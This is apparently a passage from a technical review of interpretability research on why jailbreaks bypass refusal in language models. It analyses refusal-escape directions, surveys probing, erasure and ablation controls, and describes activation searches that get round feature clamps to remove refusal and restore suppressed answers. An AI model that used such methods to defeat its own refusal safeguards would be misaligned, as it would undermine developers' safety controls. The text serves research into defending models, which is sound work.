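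One exception is ReLU, an activation function that is exactly 0 for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. A network can use ReLUs to build a gate that is exactly 0 in one region and exactly 1 in another. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to a region where every ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero. For mixture-of-experts models, they also restrict it to a region where the choice of experts doesn't change. The harmful and benign regions must both fit inside that region, so the theorem doesn't connect them if a model sends harmful and benign requests to different experts.

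The theorem concerns open regions of the input space, which are full of blends that nobody can type, but real prompts are isolated points. There are finitely many of them if their length is limited and the vocabulary is fixed. An analytic function can take any chosen values at finitely many points, so the theorem doesn't exclude a model in which R is zero at every harmful prompt a person could write and benign behaviour is intact at every benign one. Such a model might still be easy to jailbreak, because rewording a prompt moves it from one isolated point to another, and the slope at the first point may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour at the second.

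First-order estimates can mislead even over short distances. In the normalisation example, the slope of −0.5 gives an estimated harm value of 0.95 when the second coordinate rises by 0.1, and the true value is 0.951. For an increase of 1, the estimate is 0.5 and the true value is 0.63.

Harmful meaning has the same problem. Suppose the model's measure of harm is x₁ − x₂². At (1, 0) its slope along the second axis is zero, so a small change to x₂ counts as preserving the meaning. But raising x₂ to 1 lowers the measure from 1 to 0. Checking only the starting prompt would miss this drop. Requiring the path to stay at right angles to U at every point would prevent it, because at (1, 0.5) the second axis is no longer at right angles to U. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful meaning in real models may depend on structure that no local, first-order description captures.

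R also doesn't measure how far the score has to move. Suppose a refused prompt is 5 units short of being answered. If the answering score rises by 0.01 for each unit of movement along R, then on a straight-line estimate the attacker needs to move 500 units, which may be far outside anything that tokens can produce. If the score rises by 2 per unit, the distance is 2.5 units. A developer who steers the model towards refusal can increase the gap without changing R. For example, in the two-coordinate model whose answering score is −3h + 2s, subtracting a constant from the score leaves its slope at (−3, 2). The model becomes harder to move from refusing to answering, but its refusal-escape direction and every source behind it stay the same.

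## What the formula shows in five language models

Applying the formula to a real model requires choosing a harmful-meaning subspace U, a refuse-or-answer direction Y and a path from the refused prompt to the jailbreak. Chen and colleagues made these choices separately for each pair of prompts, then computed the refusal-escape direction R and its sources in five chat models. Some of their results follow from these choices and would hold for almost any model.

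### Prompts, attacks and the judge

The models were Qwen3 4B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the chat versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The team applied five published attacks to harmful prompts from several public test sets. GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer keep the original request and put other text around it. GCG uses gradients to find a string of text, often meaningless, to append. AutoDAN evolves more natural wording with a genetic algorithm, and GPTFuzzer mutates existing jailbreak templates. TAP and ReNeLLM change the request itself. TAP has a language model search for a wording that works, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and sets it in a plausible scenario.

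The team collected 100 pairs for each model and attack, or 2,500 in total. They included only pairs in which the model refused the original prompt but answered the jailbreak.

The judge was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier that labels each reply as a refusal or not. Every reply without a refusal counted as a successful jailbreak, which is a looser standard than requiring a harmful answer. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes an audit of 300 replies in which Qwen3Guard's refusal labels were 88.7% accurate. The auditors also classified 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts, and found 25 harmful, 9 partly refusing and 6 confused or irrelevant. The rates may differ in English, but confused replies are a particular concern here because Chen and colleagues also used the judge on outputs from the blended token vectors along each path.

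### How the team chose the path, Y and U

The two prompts in a pair usually differ in length, so the team first aligned their tokens. An algorithm finds the longest run of tokens that the prompts share, then repeats the search on either side of it. Where no shared tokens remain, it pairs the two tokens with the most similar vectors. It matches any token left over with a vector of zeros. If the request is "A B C" and the jailbreak is "P A B C Q", the path starts at "0 A B C 0" and runs in a straight line to the jailbreak, so P and Q grow from zero to full size while A, B and C stay the same.

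For Y, the team compared the scores that the model gives each possible next token after the two prompts. Let h_r and h_a be the model's final vectors at the last token of the refused prompt and of the jailbreak, and let W be the matrix that turns a final vector into token scores. Then

v = W(h_a − h_r), and Y = Wᵀv, scaled to length 1

The direction Y includes everything that differs between the two predictions, so if the jailbreak asks for a story, Y points partly towards words that open stories. The jailbreak has to score higher along Y than the refused prompt, because the difference (h_a − h_r)·Wᵀv equals v·v, which is positive whenever the predictions differ. The same would be true if Y were computed from two harmless prompts.

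U is the line along which small changes to the plain harmful prompt most affect the answering score. In the formula, it is the line through G, the pulled-back Y. Chen and colleagues assume that a model's decision on a plain harmful request depends mainly on the request's harmful meaning, so whatever changes that decision can stand in for harm. They extend U to the longer, padded prompt by putting zeros at every placeholder, and keep it fixed along the whole path.

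This choice avoids relying on a separately trained probe, which might be unreliable, but it leaves the experiments without an independent measurement of harm. In the earlier example with an answering score of −3h + 2s, this definition would make U the line through (−3, 2) instead of the h axis, and R would be zero instead of (0, 2), because any influence of style at the plain prompt counts as harm.

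### Padding breaks a cancellation that the definitions impose

At the plain harmful prompt, R is therefore zero in every model. The team found that normalisation, residual addition, attention, the MLPs and the terminal source all made nonzero contributions. These had to cancel because the formula is exact and the total is zero by definition.

The team then added the placeholders, but not yet the jailbreak's words. The contributions no longer cancelled, and R became much larger than zero in all five models. Chen and colleagues explain that the new positions open new channels through which the sources can reach the input. Attackers do exploit such channels, since a model reads whatever text they add. But U is zero at the placeholders, so any sensitivity to those positions counts towards R in full. R would stay at zero only if the placeholders had no influence on the answering score and the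 slopes at the other positions still lay along U. A padded request for a recipe would almost certainly give a nonzero R too.

Only the size of R could be informative, and normalisation may inflate it. RMSNorm adds a small constant, ε, to the mean square. Ignoring the gains, its slope at a vector of zeros is 1/√ε, which is 1,000 if ε is one millionth. For a real token vector with a root mean square of 0.02, the slope is at most about 50. The first normalisation would then magnify a small change at a placeholder about 20 times as much as one at a real token.

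That steepness disappears almost as soon as the placeholder grows from zero. Extrapolating from the slope at zero would give a placeholder with a root mean square of 0.02 a normalised size of 20, but its actual normalised size would be about 1. These numbers are illustrative, and the effect concerns only the input to the first attention sublayer. Still, a slope measured at a vector of zeros poorly predicts the effect of adding a real word.

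### The prominence of the terminal source

After padding, the terminal source made the steadiest and most prominent contribution in all five models. The team also measured how well each contribution lined up with the path at four points in the stretch where the answering score rises. The terminal source was again the most consistently positive, while normalisation, residual addition, attention and the MLPs were more scattered. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that these jailbreaks work mainly through normalisation or residual connections, although both contribute.

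Chen and colleagues conclude that models retain substantial side-channels, meaning influences on the decision to refuse that bypass the model's reading of harm. They suggest that defences focus particularly on the terminal source.

The terminal source may be large for a less interesting reason. It is the part of Y that lies outside the pushed-forward U, and here U is a single line. Y is nonzero only at the last token, but changing a word in the prompt usually moves the final vectors of many tokens. If it moves 25 of them by equal amounts, the change at the last token is only a fifth as long as the whole change. The cosine between the pushed-forward line and Y is then at most 0.2, so the terminal source keeps at least 98% of Y's length. It would be this large even if the decision to refuse depended only on harm, in which case the leakage sources would cancel the terminal source's effect at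 the input.

A harmful-meaning subspace with more dimensions could contain more of Y and leave a smaller terminal source. Until someone repeats the measurement with such a subspace, we can't tell whether the result reflects a real side-channel or an overly narrow definition of harm.

### Where on the path the models switch

The team also recorded where on each path the judge first counted the model's output as a successful jailbreak. In the Qwen3 models, many of these switches came within the first 5% of the path. Llama and the Gemma models typically switched later, often between 20% and 60%. The switch points varied more for GCG than for the other attacks, perhaps because its meaningless strings work only when nearly complete.

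Chen and colleagues think the early switches show that Qwen3's safety training is more vulnerable to small changes near a harmful prompt. But 5% of the path needn't be a small change to what the model computes, because normalisation enlarges small vectors. With the same illustrative numbers, an added token at 5% of its full size has a root mean square of 0.001. RMSNorm raises this to about 0.71, compared with about 1 for the token at full size. At 20% of the path, the normalised value is 0.97. The first attention sublayer would therefore receive most of the added text's signal almost from the start, although the token's residual stream would still hold only a small fraction of it.

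The size of a model's token vectors relative to √ε determines how quickly this happens, so the same percentage may represent quite different changes in different models. A comparison of vulnerability would have to allow for that and for mistakes by the judge, since a single mislabelled refusal early on the path is enough to produce an early switch.

### A ratio that must equal 1 for three of the attacks

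The finding that seems to support the theory most directly is a ratio. At each of the four points, the team divided the change in the answering score that R accounts for by the whole change:

ρ = (X′·R)/(X′·G)

Here X′ is the direction of the path and G is the slope of the answering score at that point. The ratio was close to 1 for every model and every attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal-escape directions account for most of the shift from refusing to answering.

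For GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, the published definitions force this result. If u is a vector of length 1 along U, then R = G − (u·G)u, and

ρ = 1 − (X′·u)(u·G)/(X′·G)

These attacks keep the request intact, so its tokens are the same at both ends of the path and X′ is zero at their positions. u is zero at all the added positions. X′·u is therefore zero, and ρ equals 1 whatever the model computes, provided the score is changing.

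In a small example, the prompt has one original and one added position, each with a single coordinate. Let u = (1, 0) and G = (5, 2), so R = (0, 2).

| What the attack does | X′ | X′·R | X′·G | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds text only | (0, 3) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Adds text and changes the request | (1, 3) | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |

Replacing the 5 in G with any other number does not change the first row. In a real model, the ratio could differ slightly from 1 if the added text changed how the tokeniser splits the first or last word of the request.

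GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer supplied 1,500 of the 2,500 pairs. The algebra holds whether or not the attack succeeds or the original request is harmful. A failed suffix would also give a ratio of 1, and so would a harmless addition asking the model to explain why nobody should carry out the request. This addition completely changes the prompt's meaning, but the definition treats the harmful meaning as unchanged.

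The argument doesn't cover TAP and ReNeLLM, which alter the request. Their paths can change positions where u is nonzero, so the ratio could have been well below 1, but it wasn't. The measurement is still weak, because U is one line in a space that has about 80,000 dimensions even for a 20-token prompt. If the cosine between X′ and G were 0.01, replacing U with a random line would typically move the ratio away from 1 by only about 0.1%. The ratio needs a comparison with random lines before it can count as evidence about harmful meaning.

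There is also some reason to expect a lower ratio from attacks that reword the request. *HARC* (2026) tracks separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal while a model reads a prompt. A jailbreak called DAN suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, which fits Chen and colleagues' assumption that jailbreaks preserve harmful meaning. PAIR, which like TAP uses a language model to write its attacks, drove the harmfulness signal below zero. If TAP does the same, part of its effect comes from changing how the model represents harm, and a good choice of U should capture that part. A ratio near 1 would then suggest that the line used in the experiments doesn't capture it.

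### Tests that could settle the matter

Chen and colleagues describe their choices as one controlled way of applying the theory, and they list most of the tests they did not run. They did not remove R or any of its sources to check whether jailbreaks then failed. They also did not compare the jailbreaks with failed attacks or with benign rewrites of the same prompts. The paper came out in May 2026, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

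Other jailbreak studies have run similar interventions. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 225 successful jailbreaks of a Llama model and 438 of a Gemma 3 model. Llama refused again after an average of six to eight patches to internal values in its early layers, and Gemma after about nine in its later layers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies attacks that write the opening of the model's reply, adds the controls such a test would need. Adding one direction during the first half of the reply raised refusal from about 0% to 74%, while a random direction of the same length did not restore any refusals. On benign prompts under the same attack, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%.

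A component can also line up closely with an attack without being enough to explain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes four successful attacks in which the researchers set to zero the three internal features that had grown most. None of the replies turned back into a refusal. Four cases are very few, but the terminal source could fail the same test, since the evidence for it is also based on how closely it lines up with an attack.

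Under the team's definitions, the contributions sum to zero at the plain harmful prompt, so deleting only the terminal source would leave the others uncancelled and create a refusal-escape direction where there was none. A useful experiment would have to reduce the total, confirm that it also fell at padded and reworded prompts, and then rerun the attacks from scratch against the changed model.

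## Probes and controls that identify the route

If a behaviour survives an edit, some of the information that produces it must have reached the output by a route the edit left open. A probe can locate information that such a route might carry, but a researcher has to intervene on that information to show that the model uses it.

### What a linear probe can establish

A linear probe is a classifier that computes one weighted sum of an activation's coordinates:

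score = w·x + b

To train a probe for harmfulness, a researcher records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token for many prompts and labels each prompt harmful or harmless. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights w and bias b until the probe's score is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones.

With thousands of coordinates and few prompts, a probe can fit any labels, even random ones. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, faced this problem with Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 coordinates per token. On 100 prompts that conflicted mildly with common values, the model asked a clarifying question 42 times instead of answering. The probe predicted whether the model would ask or answer from the activation just before the reply. Jalal-Kamali scored the probe only on held-out prompts and repeated the whole procedure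 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, peaked at 87%. From layer 16 onwards, the probe trained on the real labels beat all 200 trained on shuffled labels.

Some of that accuracy came from the prompts rather than the model's decision. The prompts that led to questions were more ambiguous, so a probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that hadn't written the replies, still reached 72%. Harmfulness probes need the same comparison, since almost any language model represents the harmful words it reads.

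A probe that passes these checks still shows only that the information is present. Suppose the stream is (h, s), where h is harm and s is style, and every later layer ignores h. A probe can then predict harm perfectly from h, even though h has no effect on the reply.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a mismatch of this kind in BERT, an older language model. They removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. This hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 11, although probes identified parts of speech best from earlier layers.

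### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models put each instruction into a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the team averaged the vectors of harmful prompts that the model had refused and, separately, those of harmless prompts that it had answered. They then checked which average each remaining prompt resembled, whether it was a harmful prompt that the model had answered or a harmless one that it had refused.

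At the last instruction token, the exceptions mostly resembled prompts that matched them in harmfulness, but at the last template token they resembled prompts that had received the same response. Leaving out the template tokens also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, with smaller drops in the other two models. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form partly at the template tokens.

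A difference of means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, so projecting out the refusal direction would leave more than 99% of the harmfulness direction's length. Residual connections could carry that remainder to later layers.

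The harmfulness and refusal directions both cause refusals, so the team needed a test to tell them apart. After each prompt, the team added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless prompts, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

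This shows that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm, because that direction also makes refusal words such as "No" more likely, which could hide such a change.

Jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes or templates lowered the refusal reading, often without removing the harmfulness reading. Persuasive rewording sometimes gave a harmful prompt a harmfulness reading like that of a harmless one.

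Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness reading hardly changed. The team reports similar results for the refusal representation. If a refusal reading can stay nearly the same when a model stops refusing, the reading alone can't show that refusal still works.

### What concept erasure guarantees

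Concept erasure is the formal version of removing a direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced one method, iterative null-space projection (INLP). A researcher trains a linear classifier for a concept, projects out the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. This repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

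Belrose and colleagues define success by a probe's average loss instead of its accuracy. They call a representation linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function (the kind normally used to train probes). They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Any weighted sum of coordinates then has the same average for harmful and harmless prompts.

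If r is the difference between the two means, directional ablation makes the means equal by projecting r out, so the theorem's guarantee applies. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection guarded gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. But the guarantee covers only the layer, token position and kind of prompt used to compute r. Arditi and colleagues remove the same r at every layer, and the difference between the means may point in a different direction at other layers.

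LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. For two classes, both methods move x along the difference of means δ, but by different amounts:

Directional ablation: x − δ(δ·x)/(δ·δ)

LEACE: x − δ(δ·Σ⁻¹(x − x̄))/(δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

Here x̄ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Suppose δ = (1, 0), x̄ is zero and Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Ablation turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), while LEACE turns it into (2, 2), because LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the data have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance.

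### How later layers can restore an erased concept

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show this with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so the representation is linearly guarded. (A well-placed line would still classify three of the four points correctly, because the guarantee concerns average loss.)

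The residual connection carries x₁ and x₂ past the eraser, so an MLP can recover the classes with two ReLU neurons. One computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 for both harmful points and 0 for both harmless ones. If the MLP writes that sum along r, a linear probe can read harmfulness again one step after the erasure.

*Null It Out* reports a real case, though with static word vectors rather than a language model's activations. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, while a small ReLU network still reached 85.0%. This shows that a route could exist, but the researchers trained that network to recover the information, and a language model's own layers may never compute the combination needed to do so.

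An edit at one layer changes what later layers compute. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted LEACE to the first layer, ran the edited activations through to the next, fitted it again there, and so on. In LLaMA 7B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An earlier method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. Much of that increase probably came from damage to other information.

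### Freezing the normalisation factor

To test whether rescaling restored a behaviour, a researcher can run the edited model twice, once as usual and once with the normalisation factors frozen at their values from the unedited run. Rushing and Nanda used this comparison for ordinary text prediction. In the earlier example, where ablating one coordinate of (3, 1, 1, 1) doubled the others after RMSNorm, freezing the factor would leave them unchanged. If refusal returns in the ordinary run but not in the frozen one, its return depends on rescaling.

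*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deleted a few unusually large coordinates from the inputs to attention. Freezing the rescaling factor raised a 340-million-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 4.5% to 15.2%, but lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's from 28.9% to 22.3%. So ordinary rescaling had worsened the damage in the smaller model and partly offset it in the larger one.

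Freezing normalisation can also rule out rescaling as an explanation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same two-name task in GPT-2 Small as Ahmad and colleagues. The model's original preference for the right name was 2.57, and deleting the three main attention heads changed it by only 0.28 because other heads compensated. The team ranked every other head by how much more its deletion mattered once the main three were gone. The known backup heads stood out more clearly with normalisation frozen, so rescaling did not make them look important.

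Freezing the normalisation factor can give a sublayer vectors of a length it never received in training, and it leaves every other non-linear operation in place. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing LayerNorm from a GPT-2 model did not make gradient-based estimates of a component's effect more accurate. According to *AtP* (2024), freezing the factor in such estimates tends to help when an edit changes the residual stream's direction a lot and to hurt when the edit is small.

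### Patching one path at a time

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Residual connections deliver each sublayer's output to every later sublayer, so copying a whole output affects many routes at once. Path patching changes only what one component passes to one other component.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal steering this way in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They ranked the connections by estimated importance, kept the top ones as a "circuit" and held all the others at their unsteered values. The share of the steering effect that survives is

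faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_unsteered)/(m_steered − m_unsteered)

where m is the score of the token that the steered model prefers minus the score of the token that the unsteered model prefers. If m is −2 without steering, 6 with it and 4.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%.

Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to carry 85% of the effect. The remaining connections alone carried almost none of it, and random circuits twice as large as that small set carried less than 10%.

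The team then steered the models with every attention score held at its unsteered value. Performance fell by only 8.83% on average, so most of the steering effect must travel through what the heads copy and through the MLPs. Rescaled queries and keys can act only through the scores, so they are a minor route for refusal steering in these models. The experiment didn't test directional ablation.

Steering vectors from three methods used largely interchangeable circuits, even though the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. So a low cosine, such as the 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal, is not enough to show that two directions act through separate routes. The added question about harm is better evidence of separate routes.

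Researchers often train a direction to have the largest possible effect, which can point to a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the answering score is 2a − b, and changing the prompt raises both a and b from 0 to 1. Copying the whole state raises the score by 1, but copying only a raises it by 2. A search for the largest effect therefore picks a, even though b always cancels half of that effect in normal use.

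In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to first order, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, a direction trained on the usual objective moved the answer about three times as far as copying the whole state just before the output. Some trained directions had effects at places where copying the whole state had none. When the training target was the whole input's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. The tasks did not involve refusal, but the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised should also be compared with a whole-state patch.

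### Varying the strength of an edit

Directional ablation can also be partial:

x − β(r·x)r, with β between 0 and 1

Partial ablation at β = ½ removes half of the component along r. Like the doses Ahmad and colleagues used to test their affine law, it can help tell a fixed counterweight from a backup. Gong and colleagues compared only the intact model with full deletion, so their ranking can't separate the two.

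Varying the strength also reveals when an effect depends on an extreme push. Jalal-Kamali took the difference of means between prompts that led to clarifying questions and prompts that led to answers, at layer 40 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Adding it to the stream at different strengths changed how often the model asked a question on 50 test prompts:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
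|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that asked a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The stream's median length at that layer was 12.1, so the strongest pushes were about as long as the stream. A push of that length at right angles to the stream would shrink everything else by about 30% after normalisation. The steady change at small strengths is therefore better evidence about the model's normal behaviour than the 86% figure.

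### Ablating a random direction

Deleting any direction might disturb a model enough to change its behaviour. To check for this, Jalal-Kamali projected out the fitted direction at all 80 layers, then did the same with a random direction. The experiment ran twice, with the halves of the prompt set swapping between fitting and testing:

| Test half | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
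|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The numbers are counts of replies that asked a clarifying question. Random ablation changed the text of 42 replies in the first half and 44 in the second, but it had almost no effect on how often the model asked one. Disturbance of that size therefore can't explain the drop under the fitted direction.

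The fitted directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they were unlikely to be due to chance in the sample. Directions from a regularised regression predicted the behaviour about as well, but their cosine similarity across the halves was only 0.29, so equally accurate probes can point in quite different directions.

However, ablating a random direction is a weak control because it barely changes the residual stream. In 8,192 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with the stream is typically about 0.011, so ablating it removes about 0.13 from a vector of length 12.1. Ablating the fitted direction may remove far more. A stricter control would ablate a direction other than the fitted one that does comparable damage when removed.

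Gong and colleagues used this kind of control for attention heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to task performance and change in the model's output. Their method identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.94 when they deleted the real set, but only 0.40 when they deleted the matched sets. Guessing would score 0.5.

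The clarifying questions that survived Jalal-Kamali's ablation (9 in one half and 5 in the other) might have depended on another direction, but an imperfect estimate of the first direction would also let some survive. Asking a clarifying question is also a milder behaviour than refusing a harmful request, and may depend on fewer parts of the model.

### The choice of contrast prompts

The difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts also includes anything else that differs between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the direction will partly represent the topic. Matching the topics seems like a remedy.

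Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, compared directions found with topic-matched and unmatched prompts in Qwen 3.5 2B. Deleting the directions from unmatched prompts ended all ten refusals in the test at several layers, but at least nine remained in every setting when the directions came from topic-matched prompts. Geometric overlap was a poor guide to this causal effect, because both sets of directions overlapped to a similar degree with the differences between refused and answered prompts, at 60% for one matched version and 69% for the unmatched one.

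Petrov's explanation is that matching left a difference about a tenth as long, too short for deleting it to matter. Its length can't be the reason in methods that first scale r to length 1, as Arditi and colleagues do. But sampling error can more easily change the direction of a short difference. An error of length 1 at right angles to the difference turns it by about 6 degrees if its length is 10, and by 45 degrees if its length is 1.

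The unmatched direction may also have worked partly because it removed the topic. Petrov considers the topic component inert but did not delete it separately. The experiment used one small model and ten prompts per setting, so the result supports testing every direction causally but doesn't justify preferring unmatched prompts. Another way to separate refusal from content is to use harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, as Zhao and colleagues did.

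| Method | Question it answers | Main false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a weighted sum of coordinates predict the property? | The model uses the property |
| Linear concept erasure | What changes when the class means are equal at this layer? | No later layer can recover the concept |
| Frozen normalisation | Does the recovery depend on rescaling? | Whatever recovery remains must come from a backup |
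| Path patching | Which connections carry the effect? | A direction trained for a large effect shows the model's normal route |
| Varied strength | Does the behaviour change gradually or suddenly? | An effect at extreme strength also occurs in normal use |
| Random-direction ablation | Would deleting any direction have the same effect? | The random deletion was as disruptive as the real one |
| Topic-matched contrast prompts | Does the direction still work without differences in topic? | A direction that fails shows that refusal has no direction of its own |

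## Tests of whether suppressed behaviour can be recovered

To find out whether a suppressed behaviour can return, researchers have to try to bring it back while the edit stays in place, because probes and path patching can't show this.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested whether they could recover behaviours that they had suppressed by clamping features of a sparse autoencoder. They found ways around the clamps, but only for someone who can alter the model's activations. Researchers studying unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, test for recovery by briefly retraining the model or by trying to read the knowledge from its intermediate layers.

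### Searching for a way around a clamp

For a residual-stream vector x, let z = E(x) be the SAE's feature values and D(z) the approximation of x that it rebuilds from them. The SAE reconstruction error is then x − D(z), and the clamped vector keeps it:

x_clamped = D(z with the chosen features fixed) + (x − D(z))

Suppose an SAE has a single feature, which reads the first coordinate and writes it back. For x = (5, 2, 1), the SAE reproduces (5, 0, 0) and the error is (0, 2, 1). Clamping the feature to 0 gives (0, 2, 1), so the error passes through unchanged.

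Cui and colleagues add a small vector δ to the clamped stream and adjust it until the original behaviour returns. The clamp stays on during the search and while the model replies, and the weights don't change. The team keeps δ at right angles to the clamped features' encoder directions so that the search can't push those features back to their old values. If the SAE's reading of a feature is a·x + b, where a is its encoder direction, and a·δ = 0, adding δ leaves the reading the same.

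At each step, the gradient g gives the change to δ that would most help recovery, and the team removes the part of g that lies along the encoder directions. For one direction a of length 1, this is g − (a·g)a, the same projection as in directional ablation. For several independent directions, let A be the matrix that has them as its columns. The projected gradient is then

g − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀg

The middle factor corrects for overlap between the directions. Suppose they are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and g = (2, 1, 3). The formula gives (0, 0, 3), which changes neither feature. Subtracting the two components separately would remove their overlap twice and give (−1.2, −0.6, 3).

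The team counts only valid flips, where the unclamped model shows the behaviour and the clamp suppresses it. Without this restriction, a clamp that worked on only 10 of 100 prompts would appear to allow at least 90% recovery, because the behaviour never stopped on the other 90.

### Clamps at several layers

When clamps act at several layers, a change δ that avoids the encoder directions at the layer where it enters can still alter a clamped feature at a later layer. Residual connections carry δ forward, and the sublayers that read it write new vectors in response.

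Suppose the first clamped feature reads x₁. A later sublayer adds x₂ to the first coordinate, and a second clamped feature then reads the result, x₁ + x₂. Adding δ = (0, 1, 0) doesn't affect the first feature but raises the second by 1.

Cui and colleagues deal with this by computing a Jacobian, J, with one row for each clamped feature at any layer. The row holds the slopes of that feature with respect to the coordinates of δ. In the example, the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The projection removes every combination of the rows:

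g − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jg

For g = (2, 1, 3), projecting out both features leaves (0, 0, 3), which changes neither feature. Projecting out only the first would leave (0, 1, 3), which changes the second.

In a real network, the slopes vary with δ because normalisation and the sublayers are non-linear. The team recomputes J at every step, but this holds the features constant only to first order, so it also measures drift, which is the length of the change in the clamped features divided by the length of their clamped values. If two features clamped at 3 and 4 moved to 2.7 and 3.6, the drift would be 0.5/5, or 0.1.

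### Results in four settings

The first setting tested whether a probe's reading could be recovered, rather than a behaviour. The clamp zeroed the features associated with one class of text, such as biographies of people in one profession, and a probe for that class stopped detecting it. The unconstrained search restored the probe's reading in 81.9% of valid flips, and the projected search in 74.9%. The projection raised the share of valid flips recovered without reactivating any clamped feature from 10% to 68%.

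This is the weakest of the four results. If a linear probe reads the residual stream directly, a large enough δ can raise the probe's score without changing the clamped features, unless the probe's direction lies entirely in the span of those features' directions. The recovery rate then depends mainly on how large a δ the researcher allows.

The second setting used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, then clamped features related to biology. This changed 91 answers. The projected search restored 90 of them with no measured drift, while the unconstrained search restored all 91 but moved the clamped features much more. In a check on six cases, the shortest changes restored no answers and longer ones restored all six, so the clamp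 had moved the model some distance from its original answers.

The third was the two-name task in GPT-2 Small. The clamp had made the model rank the wrong name above the right one in 37 cases, and both searches restored the right name in all 37.

The last setting was refusal, where the team raised the refusal features at several layers of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. With this clamp, the model refused 203 of 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set. Only 24 of these counted as valid flips, because the unclamped model also had to answer without a refusal or a safety warning. With the Jacobian projection, the search removed the refusal in 23 of the 24 cases, with a drift of 0.131. On HarmBench, it did so in all 43 valid cases, with a drift of 0.108. There, δ was on average about 5% as long as the stream it was added to.

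These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99% for 23 of 24, and 92% to 100% for 43 of 43. Even at the lower ends, the clamp could usually be bypassed, at least for this model and set of features.

### Removing a refusal and recovering the answer

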